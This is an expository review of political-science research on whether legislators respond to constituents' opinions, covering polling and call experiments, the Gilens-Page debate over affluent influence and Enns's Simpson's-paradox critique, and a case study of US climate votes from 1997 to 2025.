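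This is the most direct evidence that misperceiving public opinion limits how well legislators respond to it. But New Mexico has only 112 legislators, so neither group can have had more than 56 members, and a study that small can reliably detect only large effects. The polls were precise enough to be useful, with an average of at least 95 respondents per district and a margin of error of about 10 points or less. That is much smaller than many of the errors politicians make in estimating public opinion.

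Broockman and Skovron point out that the effect was larger among Republicans, as we would expect if Republicans had larger misperceptions of public opinion to correct. New Mexico's legislators were also unpaid, and unpaid politicians with few staff have little ability to poll their districts themselves.

If legislators who received polls shared them with colleagues who hadn't, the polls could have changed votes in both groups, and comparing the groups would understate the effect. Coppock (2014), in *Information Spillovers*, looked for such sharing among legislators with similar ideologies and concluded that the total effect was about twice the original estimate. Coppock corrected the paper in 2016 because a coding error had treated all legislators as equally similar. The corrected analysis gave too little evidence to say that sharing had affected votes, so the original estimate is the one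 to use.

The New Mexico poll moved votes toward district opinion, whether that meant yes or no. An advocacy group that sends polls to legislators will gain votes only where a majority agrees with the group and the legislator didn't know it. Where legislators overestimate support for the group's position, the group would lose votes by sending them an accurate poll.

### Emails and calls from constituents

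Campaigners more often ask supporters to contact their legislators. Daniel Bergan first tested this with the American Cancer Society during its campaign for a smoke-free workplace bill in New Hampshire. He randomly chose which legislators' constituents the campaign would ask to send emails. His 2009 paper put the effect on critical votes at about 20 percentage points, although the legislators received only about three emails each. That is less surprising given that a member of New Hampshire's 400-seat House represents only about 3,400 people.

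*Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole 2014) reports the better-documented experiment, conducted in Michigan in 2011. Bergan and Cole worked with a health coalition that wanted the state to require schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. They sorted legislators by party, chamber, past votes on bullying and other characteristics so that the groups would be comparable, then randomly assigned each one to receive no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls over two weeks.

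A consulting firm phoned people in each chosen district, read them a short description of the bill, and asked whether they would tell their legislator to support it. The firm immediately connected those who agreed. Legislators in the call groups were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill.

Michigan has only 148 legislators, so this estimate can't be precise. If three-quarters of them got calls and about 80% of all members voted yes, a simple comparison of the two groups would have a standard error of nearly 8 points. Sorting the legislators beforehand and controlling for their voting records reduces that error, but the true effect could easily be half the estimate. Small studies also tend to overestimate the effects they detect, because only large estimates are distinguishable from chance.

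More calls didn't have more effect, although the experiment was too small to rule out a modest difference between 22 calls and 65. Bergan (2015) suggests that state legislators hear so little from constituents on most issues that a handful of calls is enough. The effect also didn't vary clearly with the type of legislator. Of the ten characteristics that Bergan and Cole tested, only party made a statistically significant difference, and it was no longer significant after a correction for running ten tests. Even if there were no real differences, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of ten tests would look significant.

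The callers weren't representative of their districts, because the firm connected only people who agreed to support the bill. A minority with a good phone operation could presumably have the same effect. The experiment therefore shows that legislators respond to constituents who contact them, not that they respond to opinion in their districts.

### The polls that legislators didn't read

In *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (2020), Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter tried to repeat the success of the New Mexico study on a larger scale. They invited 2,346 sitting legislators to use an online dashboard of their constituents' opinions, based on a large 2016 survey. Despite repeated outreach, only 11% looked at it in the first of their two studies and 2.3% in the second. Those who did look were no more accurate about those opinions afterward.

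The low opening rate is well established, but there is less evidence that the information didn't help. Even if all 2,346 legislators had been in the first study, its 11% opening rate would mean only 258 people looked, and the true number was smaller because the second study's opening rate was much lower. Legislators who chose to look may also have already followed public opinion closely and had less to learn.

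### Why the results differ

The experiments tested quite different things:

| Experiment | What legislators received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Butler and Nickerson, New Mexico | Results of a poll in their district on spending proposals | Votes closer to district opinion |
| Bergan, New Hampshire | About three emails each on a smoking bill | About 20 points more support |
| Bergan and Cole, Michigan | 22 to 65 calls each on an anti-bullying bill | About 12 points more support |
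| Kalla and Porter | Invitation to an online dashboard | Few opened it; no gain in accuracy |

The simplest difference is that a phone call reaches the office whether or not the legislator is curious about public opinion, whereas a dashboard requires someone to click. The average effect of inviting legislators to use a dashboard is the share who open it multiplied by the effect on those who do. If reading a poll made a legislator 12 points more likely to vote yes, and 11% read it, the average effect would be 1.3 points. Detecting that would take roughly 14,000 legislators in each group, and the United States has only about 7,400 state legislators. A campaign with such a low opening rate could therefore change its readers' votes without any experiment being able to detect it.

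Exposure can't explain why those who opened the dashboard didn't become more accurate, so the subject probably mattered too. The New Mexico poll covered proposals made for one session, on which legislators had little other evidence of what their voters thought. The dashboard addressed misperceptions about prominent national policies, and a legislator who has discussed gun control with voters for ten years has reasons, good or bad, to doubt a web page about their opinions. Michigan's anti-bullying bill received little media coverage, and the parties hadn't taken clear positions on it, though it had opponents, including some Republicans who thought it would promote gay rights. Bergan expects calls to have less effect on publicized and polarizing issues.

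Timing may also have helped. New Mexico's legislators received their polls shortly before voting on the same proposals, and Michigan's received their calls during a campaign for a particular bill. A busy office has no immediate reason to read a general survey of constituents' opinions.

Calls and emails also provide information that a poll doesn't. Someone who agrees to talk to a legislator's office shows that they care at least a little about the bill, and may remember the vote. Paid lobbyists may be less persuasive. In four experiments in two state legislatures, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2024) found that meetings with lobbyists didn't change legislators' positions, although the lobbyists met them only once or twice.

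The congressional letter experiment suggests that it matters how constituents present themselves. More than a third of the aides who imagined letters from members of a nonprofit advocacy group said the letters were "not at all representative", compared with about a tenth of those who imagined letters from ordinary constituents. The Michigan callers were individual residents, though a campaign had recruited them.

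None of the voting experiments took place in Congress, where offices hear from many more people. Adjusted for population, 22 calls to a Michigan House member are equivalent to about 190 calls to a US House member. Congressional offices typically received 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013, so staff would probably not notice 190 calls spread over two weeks unless they all concerned a bill that nobody else was calling about. On a bill that party leaders and national groups were already fighting over, the effect would probably be well below 12 points.

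## Whose opinion policy follows: average citizens, the affluent and organized interests

The studies so far mostly treat a country or a district as having a single opinion. But if legislators listen mainly to affluent people or organized groups, a campaign that persuades average citizens might have very little effect on policy. In 2014 Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page concluded that American policymaking works this way, and the press soon reported that the rich rule. Most researchers who have since reanalyzed the same data think the claim was too strong, and the latest reanalysis suggests that the data can't settle the question.

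### Gilens's data

Gilens collected survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favored a proposed change in national policy. He excluded 84 proposals that the government had adopted only in part, leaving 1,779. For each one, he recorded whether the government adopted the change within four years of the survey.

Pollsters group incomes differently from survey to survey, so for each question Gilens fitted a curve relating support to income percentile and used it to estimate support at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. His "affluent" Americans are those at the 90th percentile. According to Enns, that meant a family income of just over $155,000 in 2022, which two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn together.

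Most proposals failed, even popular ones. Enns's *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015) reproduces Gilens's equation for proposals on which middle-income and affluent support differed by more than ten points. The equation estimates a 30% chance of adoption if half of the affluent support a proposal, 34% if 60% do, and 45% if 80% do.

### How Gilens and Page reached "little or no independent influence"

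When Gilens looked at each income group separately, he found that policy tended to follow the preferences of all of them, though somewhat more those of the affluent. This doesn't show who had influence, because the groups mostly wanted the same things. Support for policies at the 50th and 90th income percentiles had a correlation of 0.94, so policy would have appeared to follow the middle even if officials had listened only to the affluent.

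Gilens and Page tried to separate the groups by putting them in one regression:

Adoption = a + b₁ × Average citizens + b₂ × Economic elites + b₃ × Interest groups + e

"Average citizens" means support at the 50th percentile and "economic elites" means support at the 90th. The interest-group variable summarizes the positions of 43 prominent organizations. Each *b* estimates how much the chance of adoption rises with one variable when the other two stay the same. The table compares these estimates with those from models that include only one variable.

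| Variable | Alone | All three together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Gilens and Page's famous conclusion that average citizens have "little or no independent influence" is based on the estimated coefficient of 0.03 for average citizens' preferences, after controlling for those of the affluent and interest groups. They accepted that average citizens often get the policies they want, but argued that this happens because the affluent want the same policies, and that average citizens' views have almost no additional effect.

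An ordinary regression on these data gave results that Gilens and Page considered implausible. They attributed this to errors that the two opinion measures share because both come from the same survey question, so odd wording or an unlucky sample will push them in the same direction. By comparing similar questions from the same year, they estimated that shared error accounted for 17% of the relationship between the two measures. Removing it lowered the correlation from 0.94 to 0.78.

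The 0.03 depends heavily on that correction. If the two groups' support varies about equally, and we ignore interest groups, a standard formula gives the coefficient for average citizens:

b₁ = (0.64 − r × 0.81) ÷ (1 − r²)

Here *r* is the correlation between the two groups after the correction. Swapping 0.64 and 0.81 gives the coefficient for elites.

| Correlation after the correction | Average citizens | Economic elites |
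|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| 0.85 | −0.17 | 0.96 |
| 0.94 (no correction) | −1.04 | 1.79 |

The second row is close to the published result. A slightly larger correction would have given average citizens some influence, and a smaller one would have implied that their support makes a policy *less* likely to pass. Enns argues that the estimate of shared error is almost certainly too large, which would put the true values further down the table. A negative effect is hard to believe, because it would mean that officials systematically do the opposite of what average citizens want. More likely, the model can't separate two such similar groups. The affluent have more influence than average citizens in every row, but how much more depends on the size of the shared error, which nobody knows.

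### Whether the model could have missed average citizens' influence

Critics soon objected that average and affluent citizens' opinions were too similar for a regression to separate their effects. A published critique, cited by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien in *When do the Rich Win?*, tested this on artificial data in which average citizens had influence, with a true coefficient of 0.41. Gilens and Page's method estimated that influence at essentially zero in more than 20% of the datasets.

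Gilens replied that correlation between variables makes estimates less precise but doesn't bias them, and that the standard error on the 0.03 estimate was only 0.08. He also found two problems with the simulation. The critic had converted the simulated outcomes to yes or no after setting the coefficients, which shrank the 0.41 coefficient to 0.30. The critic had then kept only the roughly 5% of datasets that resembled the real one in certain ways, and in those the average coefficient was 0.11. When Gilens removed both steps, fewer than 1% of the datasets gave a result near zero.

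This is a good answer to the simulation, but the small standard error depends on the correction for shared error being right, and that correction is the weakest part of the model. Even if the coefficients are right, the model explains only about 7% of the variation in which proposals passed, which is too little to show that anyone dominates policymaking.

### Who wins when the groups disagree

Branham and colleagues compared only which side the majority of each group took, without the regression. Middle-income and affluent majorities agreed on 89.6% of the proposals. On the other 185, policy matched the affluent majority's preference 53% of the time and the middle-income majority's 47%. That is a difference of 11 proposals over 22 years, which chance could easily produce.

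An even split of wins doesn't show equal influence, though. A group wins either when it gets a change it wants or when a change it opposes fails. Since most proposals fail, the group that more often opposes change has an advantage, and on these 185 proposals that was usually the middle. The same counts also give the share of proposals that the government adopted:

| Majority position | Proposals | Adopted |
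|---|---|---|
| Both groups opposed | 616 | 23% |
| Only the middle in favor | 78 | 26% |
| Only the affluent in favor | 107 | 37% |
| Both groups in favor | 978 | 39% |

When most of the affluent supported a proposal, its adoption rate was about 14 points higher, whichever side the middle took. When most of the middle supported it, the rate was only two or three points higher. This is what we would expect if Gilens and Page were right. But the figures for the two disputed rows have margins of error of nearly ten points, and the difference between 26% and 37% isn't statistically significant. The proposals also overlap. At least nine of the survey questions concerned NAFTA, the trade agreement with Canada and Mexico, and each counts as a separate win for the affluent.

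The policy changes that the affluent won over the middle's opposition weren't all conservative. Branham and colleagues classified 15 as conservative, 8 as liberal (including wider access to the abortion pill RU-486), and the rest as neither. The poor did worst. Proposals that only a majority of the poor supported passed 19% of the time, compared with 24% of those that no group's majority supported, though that difference could also be chance.

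In his 2015 article, Enns makes a different argument about why middle-income people might not be badly represented. Suppose that 72% of them want more school funding and 52% want a higher minimum wage, while the figures for the affluent are 60% and 40%. The groups differ by 12 points on each policy, but both favor school funding over the minimum wage. If politicians put the more popular proposal first, they will make the same choice whichever group they listen to. Enns calls this *coincidental representation*. In Gilens's data, middle-income and affluent support differed by more than ten points on only 18% of the questions, and even on those the correlation between the two groups' support was 0.68.

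Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, answered that getting the policies you want is different from having influence over them. He added that the affluent were twice as likely as the middle to see policies they strongly favored adopted. Enns (2015), in *Reconsidering the Middle*, replied that this comparison used only 5.1% of the data. If the middle had done as well as the affluent on those proposals, about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004, or 1.1% of the total, would have been different.

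Enns is probably right that middle-income citizens lost few outcomes, but Gilens's distinction matters more to a consensus campaign, which needs a change in opinion to cause a change in policy. Opinion in different income groups tends to move in parallel, which helps the campaign. A message that raised support by two points at every income level would reach even legislators who listened only to the affluent. A message would fail with those legislators only if the people it persuaded were mostly not affluent.

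Party probably matters more than income. From 1999 to 2002, support among strong Democrats and strong Republicans differed by at least ten points on 72% of questions. Republicans mostly controlled Congress in that period, and policy followed the preferences of strong Republicans (a coefficient of 0.79) but had no detectable relationship with those of strong Democrats (0.10). A campaign that persuaded only one party's supporters might have to wait until that party held power to change policy.

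### Senators and their poorer constituents

Gilens measured whether policies passed, not how individual members voted. In *Unequal Democracy* (2008), Larry Bartels compared senators' roll-call votes with the ideology of their low-, middle- and high-income constituents, using surveys from 1988 to 1992. High-income opinion predicted senators' votes best, middle-income opinion less well, and low-income opinion not at all.

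Bhatti and Erikson (2008), in *How Poorly are the Poor Represented in the US Senate?*, found that this result depended on an arbitrary choice of scale. Bartels had measured ideology from −1 to +1 and multiplied each income group's average ideology by the group's share of the state's population. If poor people are a third of a state's population and their average ideology is moderate, the product is zero. On the survey's original scale of 1 to 7, a moderate scores 4, so the product is 1.33, and it rises with poor people's share of the population even if their opinions don't change. On the 1-to-7 scale, all three groups seemed about equally influential.

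Adding the groups' population shares to the model as separate variables fixed the problem, and both scales then gave Bartels's result. But the surveys had interviewed an average of only 48 low-income people per state, and sampling error accounted for half or more of the apparent differences between states. Bhatti and Erikson repeated the analysis with 155,000 interviews from 2000 and 2004, and with exit polls from 2004. They found no statistical evidence that senators favored any income group. They don't claim to have shown that senators represented the groups equally, because the ideologies of rich and poor were almost impossible to separate statistically across states.

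Other studies of legislators also disagree. *Senators of both parties respond to the preferences of the wealthy* (Hayes, 2013) found that senators responded only to their upper-income constituents from 2001 to 2010. Bartels himself couldn't rule out that House members responded equally to everyone. Eric Brunner, Stephen Ross and Ebonya Washington compared California legislators' votes on 77 proposals with how the state's richest and poorest neighborhoods had voted on the same proposals. They concluded that lower income didn't mean less representation. Like Matsusaka's work, their study uses real votes instead of polls, although neighborhoods are only a rough guide to the incomes of the people in them.

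### How selecting disagreements can create a false result

Gilens also separated the income groups by keeping only the proposals with a *preference gap*, or difference in support between two groups, of more than ten percentage points. Many other researchers copied this method. On the 723 proposals where the 10th and 90th income percentiles differed by that much, responsiveness was 0.46 for the affluent and 0.02 for the poor.

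Enns showed in 2026 that this method can produce a result like Gilens's even if policy responds equally to both groups. The cause is *Simpson's paradox*, in which a pattern that exists within each part of the data disappears or reverses when the parts are combined. In an invented example with six proposals, each point of support from either income group raises the chance of adoption by 0.2 points. The chance is also 12 points higher, for some other reason, if the affluent like the proposal more than the poor do.

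| Proposal | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (affluent like it more) | 15% | 35% | 32% |
| B (affluent like it more) | 30% | 50% | 38% |
| C (affluent like it more) | 45% | 65% | 44% |
| D (poor like it more) | 35% | 15% | 20% |
| E (poor like it more) | 50% | 30% | 26% |
| F (poor like it more) | 65% | 45% | 32% |

The chance of adoption rises with support among the poor from A to C, and again from D to F. But a single line through all six proposals is exactly flat. The proposals most popular with the poor are mostly in the bottom half of the table, where everything has a lower chance of passing, and this cancels out the upward slope. For the affluent, the slope through all six is 0.48. A researcher would conclude from these slopes that policy follows the affluent and ignores the poor, although I built equal responsiveness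 into the example.

Enns tested Gilens's method on 1,000 artificial datasets that resembled Gilens's data but gave the poor and the affluent equal influence, with a coefficient of 0.164 each. The method typically estimated −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost the same as Gilens's real results. So those results can't rule out equal influence.

Enns then went back to the real data and removed the imbalance in two ways:

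1. He matched each proposal that the affluent liked more with one that they liked less but that had a similar level of support, and dropped the rest. Some of the dropping is random, so he repeated it 1,000 times. The evidence that policy ignored the poor and the middle disappeared.
2. He kept all 723 proposals and added a variable for whether the affluent liked the proposal more than the poor did. Responsiveness was then 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent.

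The same problem affects research on other groups. Two studies that used Gilens's data and preference gaps found that policy ignored women's opinions or even moved against them. Enns found that the method would also imply that policy ignored both Democrats and independents for two decades. These results disappeared too once he corrected for the paradox.

### What the corrected results can't show

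Enns shows that estimates as close as 0.33 and 0.31 can appear even when policy doesn't respond equally to rich and poor. He created more artificial data in which policy followed only the affluent, and matched the proposals as before. The estimates were 0.31 for the poor and 0.32 for the affluent. When he made policy follow only the poor, they were 0.31 for both. The groups' opinions are so similar, even where a preference gap exists, that each group's estimate also reflects the other's influence.

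The invented table has the same ambiguity. It would show the same six chances of adoption if there were no 12-point bonus, each point of support among the affluent raised the chance by 0.5 points, and each point of support among the poor lowered it by 0.1 points.

The real data also contain something like that bonus. The odds of adoption were higher for proposals that the affluent liked more than the poor did. They were about three times as high among proposals with the same level of support from the poor, and about twice as high among proposals with the same level of support from the affluent. The political scientist Robert Erikson suggested that proposals favored by lower-income people may face a harder political environment, which could include interest groups, very rich donors and politicians' own views.

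Enns doubts that the higher odds of passage are an advantage for the affluent, because they also apply to proposals that most affluent people oppose. In 1986, for example, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor supported cutting Medicare spending by $700 million. The affluent supported the cut more than the poor did, but a better chance of passage would not have pleased the 83% of affluent people who didn't support it.

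The statistician Andrew Gelman pressed Enns on this in a blog post, *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires...”*. He asked whether the original conclusions were so wrong, given that proposals still pass more often when the affluent like them more. He also wondered whether people had always taken "politicians listen to rich people, not you" as a relative claim. Enns answered that much of the coverage had taken the claim of zero influence literally, which could lead voters to think political participation is pointless. He also thought it implausible that policymakers act on the difference between income groups' support, since they don't have that information.

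However, if donors, lobbyists and officials' own social circles share the tastes of the affluent, proposals that the affluent like more would pass more often without anybody consulting a poll. Enns's work is a strong reason to stop saying that average citizens have no influence, but a much weaker reason to think they have as much as the affluent, and he doesn't claim that they do.

Gelman also described how legislators could appear to follow the affluent without responding to them. In his earlier research, the political differences between Republican and Democratic states matched the views of upper-income voters much better than those of lower-income voters. A comparison across states would therefore show officials' positions matching upper-income opinion, whatever the cause.

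### Organized interests and the very rich

Because the data can't separate income groups, Enns treated the public as a whole and compared it with interest groups, whose positions are almost unrelated to public opinion. The table shows his estimates, with every variable rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Variable | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 3.11 | 0.40 |
| Business groups | 2.37 | 0.36 |
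| Mass-based groups, such as unions, AARP and the National Rifle Association | 1.11 | 0.35 |

All three predict adoption. The difference between the public and business groups isn't statistically significant, though in a version that corrects for measurement error the public's coefficient is almost twice as large.

Because of the rescaling, each coefficient compares the lowest value in the data with the highest. Moving business groups from one extreme to the other multiplies the odds of adoption by about 11. To offset that, public support would have to move across roughly three-quarters of its range. A consensus message that raises support by a point or two would cover a tiny part of that distance, so an industry's position on a bill could matter far more. Both climate and AI legislation affect industries with a lot of money to spend.

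These estimates don't prove that either the public or business groups cause policies to pass. Business groups may choose fights they can win, and some officials probably already share their views. Public support also has a correlation of 0.95 with support among the affluent, so the public's coefficient of 3.11 could reflect the influence of the affluent alone.

On the 185 proposals where the middle and the affluent took opposite sides, Branham and colleagues found that interest groups' positions significantly predicted adoption, but neither income group's support did. They were cautious about this result because the two income groups' opinions are hard to separate, but it fits the idea that organized groups matter most when the public is divided.

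Experiments offer better evidence about cause, though on a narrower question. In a 2015 study, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had a political organization ask 191 congressional offices to meet with its members, and randomly varied whether the request revealed that the attendees were campaign donors. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when they were told this. People who get meetings have more chances to explain what they want, though a meeting doesn't guarantee a legislator's vote.

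None of this measures the influence of the very rich. Page and Gilens suspect that multimillionaires and billionaires account for much of the influence they attributed to the affluent, but a national survey reaches too few people that rich to test this. Some donor networks expect members to give more each year than a family at the 90th percentile earns. Enns suggests linking donations to legislators' behavior and surveying specific groups directly. Such studies would still miss any proposals that influential people had kept off the agenda.

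## Climate change as a test of the whole route

Climate campaigners have had more than thirty years to turn expert agreement into votes. Scientists came to agree almost unanimously, most Americans learned of that agreement, and polls have long shown majorities in favor of limiting emissions. Yet Congress has never passed a law capping the country's greenhouse gas emissions, and in 2025 it undid much of its only large climate law, passed in 2022.

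### Science, opinion and votes since 1990

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, said in its first report in 1990 that scientists would probably not be able to detect the human effect on climate unequivocally for at least a decade. By 2021 it called human influence on the climate unequivocal. The table compares the IPCC's findings with polls and votes. The figures on scientists' beliefs and on worry come from Gallup, and those on regulation come from surveys by Yale and George Mason universities. Some figures are rounded.

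| Vote in Congress | IPCC's latest finding | Say most scientists believe warming is occurring | Worry "a great deal" | Support regulating carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997: Senate sets conditions for a climate treaty, 95–0 | A "discernible human influence" (1995) | about half | about a quarter | no comparable poll |
| 2009: House passes a cap on emissions, 219–212 | Humans very likely caused most recent warming (2007) | 65% in 2008, 52% in 2010 | 41% in 2007, 28% in 2010 | about three-quarters |
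| 2022: Congress funds clean energy, 220–207 and 51–50. 2025: it cuts that funding, 218–214 and 51–50 | Human influence unequivocal (2021) | about 70% | about 40% | about three-quarters |

Public worry about climate change rose and then fell while scientific agreement moved in one direction. Gallup's figure for worry went from 26% in 2004 to 41% in 2007 and back to 28% by 2010, according to The Journalist's Resource, which summarizes research for reporters. Perceived consensus also fell, by 13 points in two years, although scientists had not become less sure. In November 2009 someone published hacked emails between climate scientists, which critics presented as proof of manipulation. That may explain part of the drop, but worry had already been falling for two years. Whatever makes people worry less about climate change apparently also makes them less likely to think that scientists agree,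 so perceived consensus is partly a result of the political fight as well as an influence on it.

The national averages also don't show how far the parties have moved apart. In the late 1990s, close to half of Republicans and of Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats and about four in ten Republicans said so. By the late 2010s, about two-thirds of Democrats worried a great deal about global warming, compared with fewer than one in five Republicans. The gap on policy is smaller, with nearly nine in ten Democrats and about half of Republicans supporting the regulation of carbon dioxide as a pollutant.

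### What moved public opinion

Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, tried to explain why public concern about climate change rose and fell. They combined 74 surveys into a quarterly index of concern from 2002 to 2010, using Stimson's method for measuring policy mood. They tested five possible influences: extreme weather, scientific information, media coverage, statements by politicians, and the work of advocacy groups on both sides. They also controlled for the economy and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

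Politicians' statements had the largest effect on public concern about climate change, while scientific information had very little and extreme weather had none. *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (Brulle and Jenkins, 2012) describes how concern rose and fell. Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* raised it strongly but briefly after its release in 2006. Republicans began questioning the seriousness of the problem in 2007, and concern declined. It rose again at the height of the House's work on a climate bill in 2009, then fell sharply when Republicans and conservative groups campaigned against a Senate version.

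The study is good evidence that ordinary scientific publishing doesn't move public opinion, but weaker evidence about consensus messages. It measured scientific information by counting research papers, major reports and articles in popular science magazines, and the 97% figure became widely known only around the end of the study period or later. Nine years of quarterly data also give just 36 observations, too few to separate so many influences reliably. Politicians also choose when to speak. Republicans may have attacked climate legislation hardest when a recession had already made voters receptive, and the model would then attribute some of the recession's effect to their statements.

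Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula also think party cues mattered most, but they emphasize cues from Democrats. After analyzing decades of news coverage alongside opinion polls and running a survey experiment, they concluded that Republican voters had turned against climate science largely in reaction to prominent Democrats who supported it in the news. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Who's to Blame for Climate Denialism?*, they argue that there is little evidence that the misinformation campaign by conservatives and industry reached the public directly. The campaign could still have worked indirectly, by persuading Republican politicians and commentators, and its effect would then show up in a study of news coverage as a party cue.

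If Republican attacks caused the turn, a campaign could avoid it by keeping Republican leaders neutral. If visible Democratic support was enough to cause it, a campaign could lose Republican voters just by winning over the Democratic Party. *An Inconvenient Truth* fits both explanations, because a former Democratic vice president explained the science.

*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) offers the most persuasive evidence that politicians caused conservatives' doubts about climate change. Many conservatives also reject the scientific consensus on evolution, but those who follow the news closely are no more likely to reject it than those who don't. On climate change, following the news is perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts. Tesler also found that conservatives' opinions on climate change varied with how common skeptical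 messages were, over time, between countries and in an experiment.

Deborah Guber's review, *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021), explains why people are so open to these signals. Most people can't assess climate science themselves, so they use their party's position as a shortcut. The gateway belief model also assumes that people can't assess the science, but it predicts that they will defer to experts. Both accounts can be true in an experiment where participants hear nothing from politicians. Once the parties disagree in public, though, these two shortcuts conflict, and on climate change many Republicans followed their party.

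### The main votes, by party

| Vote | Democrats, yes–no | Republicans, yes–no |
|---|---|---|
| Byrd-Hagel resolution, Senate, 1997 | 41–0 | 54–0 |
| Waxman-Markey bill, House, 2009 | 211–44 | 8–168 |
| Inflation Reduction Act, House, 2022 | 220–0 | 0–207 |
| Inflation Reduction Act, Senate, 2022 | 50–0 | 0–50 |
| Partial repeal, Senate, 2025 | 0–47 | 50–3 |
| Partial repeal, House, 2025 | 0–212 | 218–2 |

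Democrats in the Senate rows include independents who sit with them, and the vice president broke both 50–50 ties.

The Byrd-Hagel resolution stated that the United States shouldn't sign a climate treaty that would seriously harm its economy or that exempted developing countries from new commitments. It wasn't binding, but it signaled that the Kyoto Protocol, adopted in December 1997, could not get the two-thirds of the Senate that a treaty needs. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) lists John Kerry, Barbara Boxer and Paul Wellstone among the 95 in favor. All three strongly supported environmental regulation, so a yes vote didn't mean rejecting the science. Senators were voting on who should bear the cost, a question that agreement among climate scientists doesn't settle.

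The Waxman-Markey bill of 2009 would have created a cap-and-trade system, in which the government sets a falling limit on total emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. It aimed to cut emissions 17% below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83% below by 2050, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Climate Change and Clean Energy*. The bill passed the House, but four switched votes would have defeated it. ProPublica's *House Vote 477* shows that 44 Democrats voted against it and eight Republicans voted for it. Inside Climate News' *U.S. Climate Bill Squeaks Through the House* attributes the Democratic defections mainly to agriculture and to the South and Midwest's dependence on coal. The eight Republicans came mostly from coastal states.

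The Senate never voted on it. Democrats gave up in the summer of 2010, a few votes short. *Political lobbying and climate policy*, from emLab, an environmental economics group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, lists the usual explanations: Democrats lost their filibuster-proof majority after Senator Ted Kennedy died, President Obama put health care first, and the Tea Party movement grew.

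Instead of capping emissions, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 spent roughly $375 billion on climate, much of it through tax credits for clean energy (The Washington Times, 2022). Gazmararian, Mildenberger and Tingley (2023) argue that policies which visibly raise costs lose politically, and that the 2022 law probably succeeded in part because its drafters had learned this from Waxman-Markey and offered visible benefits. Democrats used budget reconciliation, which lets some bills pass the Senate by a simple majority, and needed every one of their senators. Winning over Joe Manchin of West Virginia, a coal state, took more than a year of talks. The bill also covered health care and taxes, so we can't tell from the vote how many members would have supported the climate provisions alone.

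Three years later, Republicans cut back these credits in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which President Trump signed on July 4, 2025. Ballotpedia's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act* lists the final votes. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), wind and solar projects kept the existing credits if they began construction by July 4, 2026. Projects that started later qualify only if they are operating by the end of 2027. The law ended the credits for buying electric vehicles in 2025 but kept those for nuclear power, geothermal energy and battery storage for longer.

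Democrats had hoped that locating clean-energy jobs in Republican districts would protect the 2022 law, but it mostly didn't, according to Latitude Media. In June 2025, 13 House Republicans wrote to the Senate that they were "deeply concerned" about cuts to the law's credits, ESG Dive reported. Only two House Republicans voted against the final bill, so at least 11 of the 13 voted for it. Statements like these are a poor guide to votes in general, as Wynes, Dickau and colleagues (2022) found in *Frequent pro-climate messaging does not predict pro-climate voting by United States legislators*.

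The climate provisions may not have decided many of the votes in 2025 either. Inside Climate News' *House Republicans Have Passed a Bill to Gut the IRA* describes energy as an afterthought in the House debate in May, behind taxes and Medicaid. The New Republic's *The 21 Republicans Who Flouted Their Voters’ Wishes on Clean Energy* points out that 68% of voters in New Jersey's 7th district worry about global warming, while their representative, Tom Kean Jr., voted for the bill. But a voter who worries about warming may not support a particular tax credit, and may still care more about taxes.

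### Constituents, weather and lobbyists

Members of Congress vote on climate bills mostly along party lines, but researchers have found that constituents' opinions have some effect. Vandeweerdt, Kerremans and Cohn (2016) used MRP, which combines national polls with census data, to estimate how concerned each district and state was about climate change. They then tested whether this concern predicted votes on cap-and-trade bills, holding constant each member's party and ideology, campaign donations and the strength of local interest groups. Members from more concerned districts and states were more likely to vote for cap-and-trade, clearly in the House and less clearly in the Senate. Because the votes might have influenced opinion, the researchers repeated the test using opinion predicted from districts' characteristics before the votes, and the relationship held.

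This is surprising because hardly any voters were choosing candidates on the issue. In polls cited in the paper, the share naming the environment as their top concern peaked at 4% in April 2007 and was 1% in October 2009, four months after the House passed Waxman-Markey. Concern about climate change may partly reflect general liberalism, since concerned districts are also generally liberal, and the paper's analysis can't determine how much of the relationship comes from that. The Senate result is also fragile, since it disappears when abstentions count as "no" votes.

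Weather offers a cleaner test because politics doesn't affect whether a state has an unusual winter. *Weather, Salience of Climate Change and Congressional Voting* found that Google searches for climate change rose with extreme temperatures and an unusual lack of snow. From 2004 to 2011, members of Congress were also more likely to take the environmental side in roll calls after abnormal weather in their home state. Brulle and colleagues found no effect of weather on national concern, but local effects could easily disappear in a national average. If the voting result is right, attention can change sitting members' votes even when opinions about policy haven't changed much.

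Bromley-Trujillo and Poe (2020) reached a similar conclusion about the states in *The importance of salience*. They compared states' climate policies with residents' opinions and with public attention to climate change, and concluded that attention matters as well as opinion. Attention could also be a result of policymaking, since a governor who proposes a climate law will make people in that state look up climate change.

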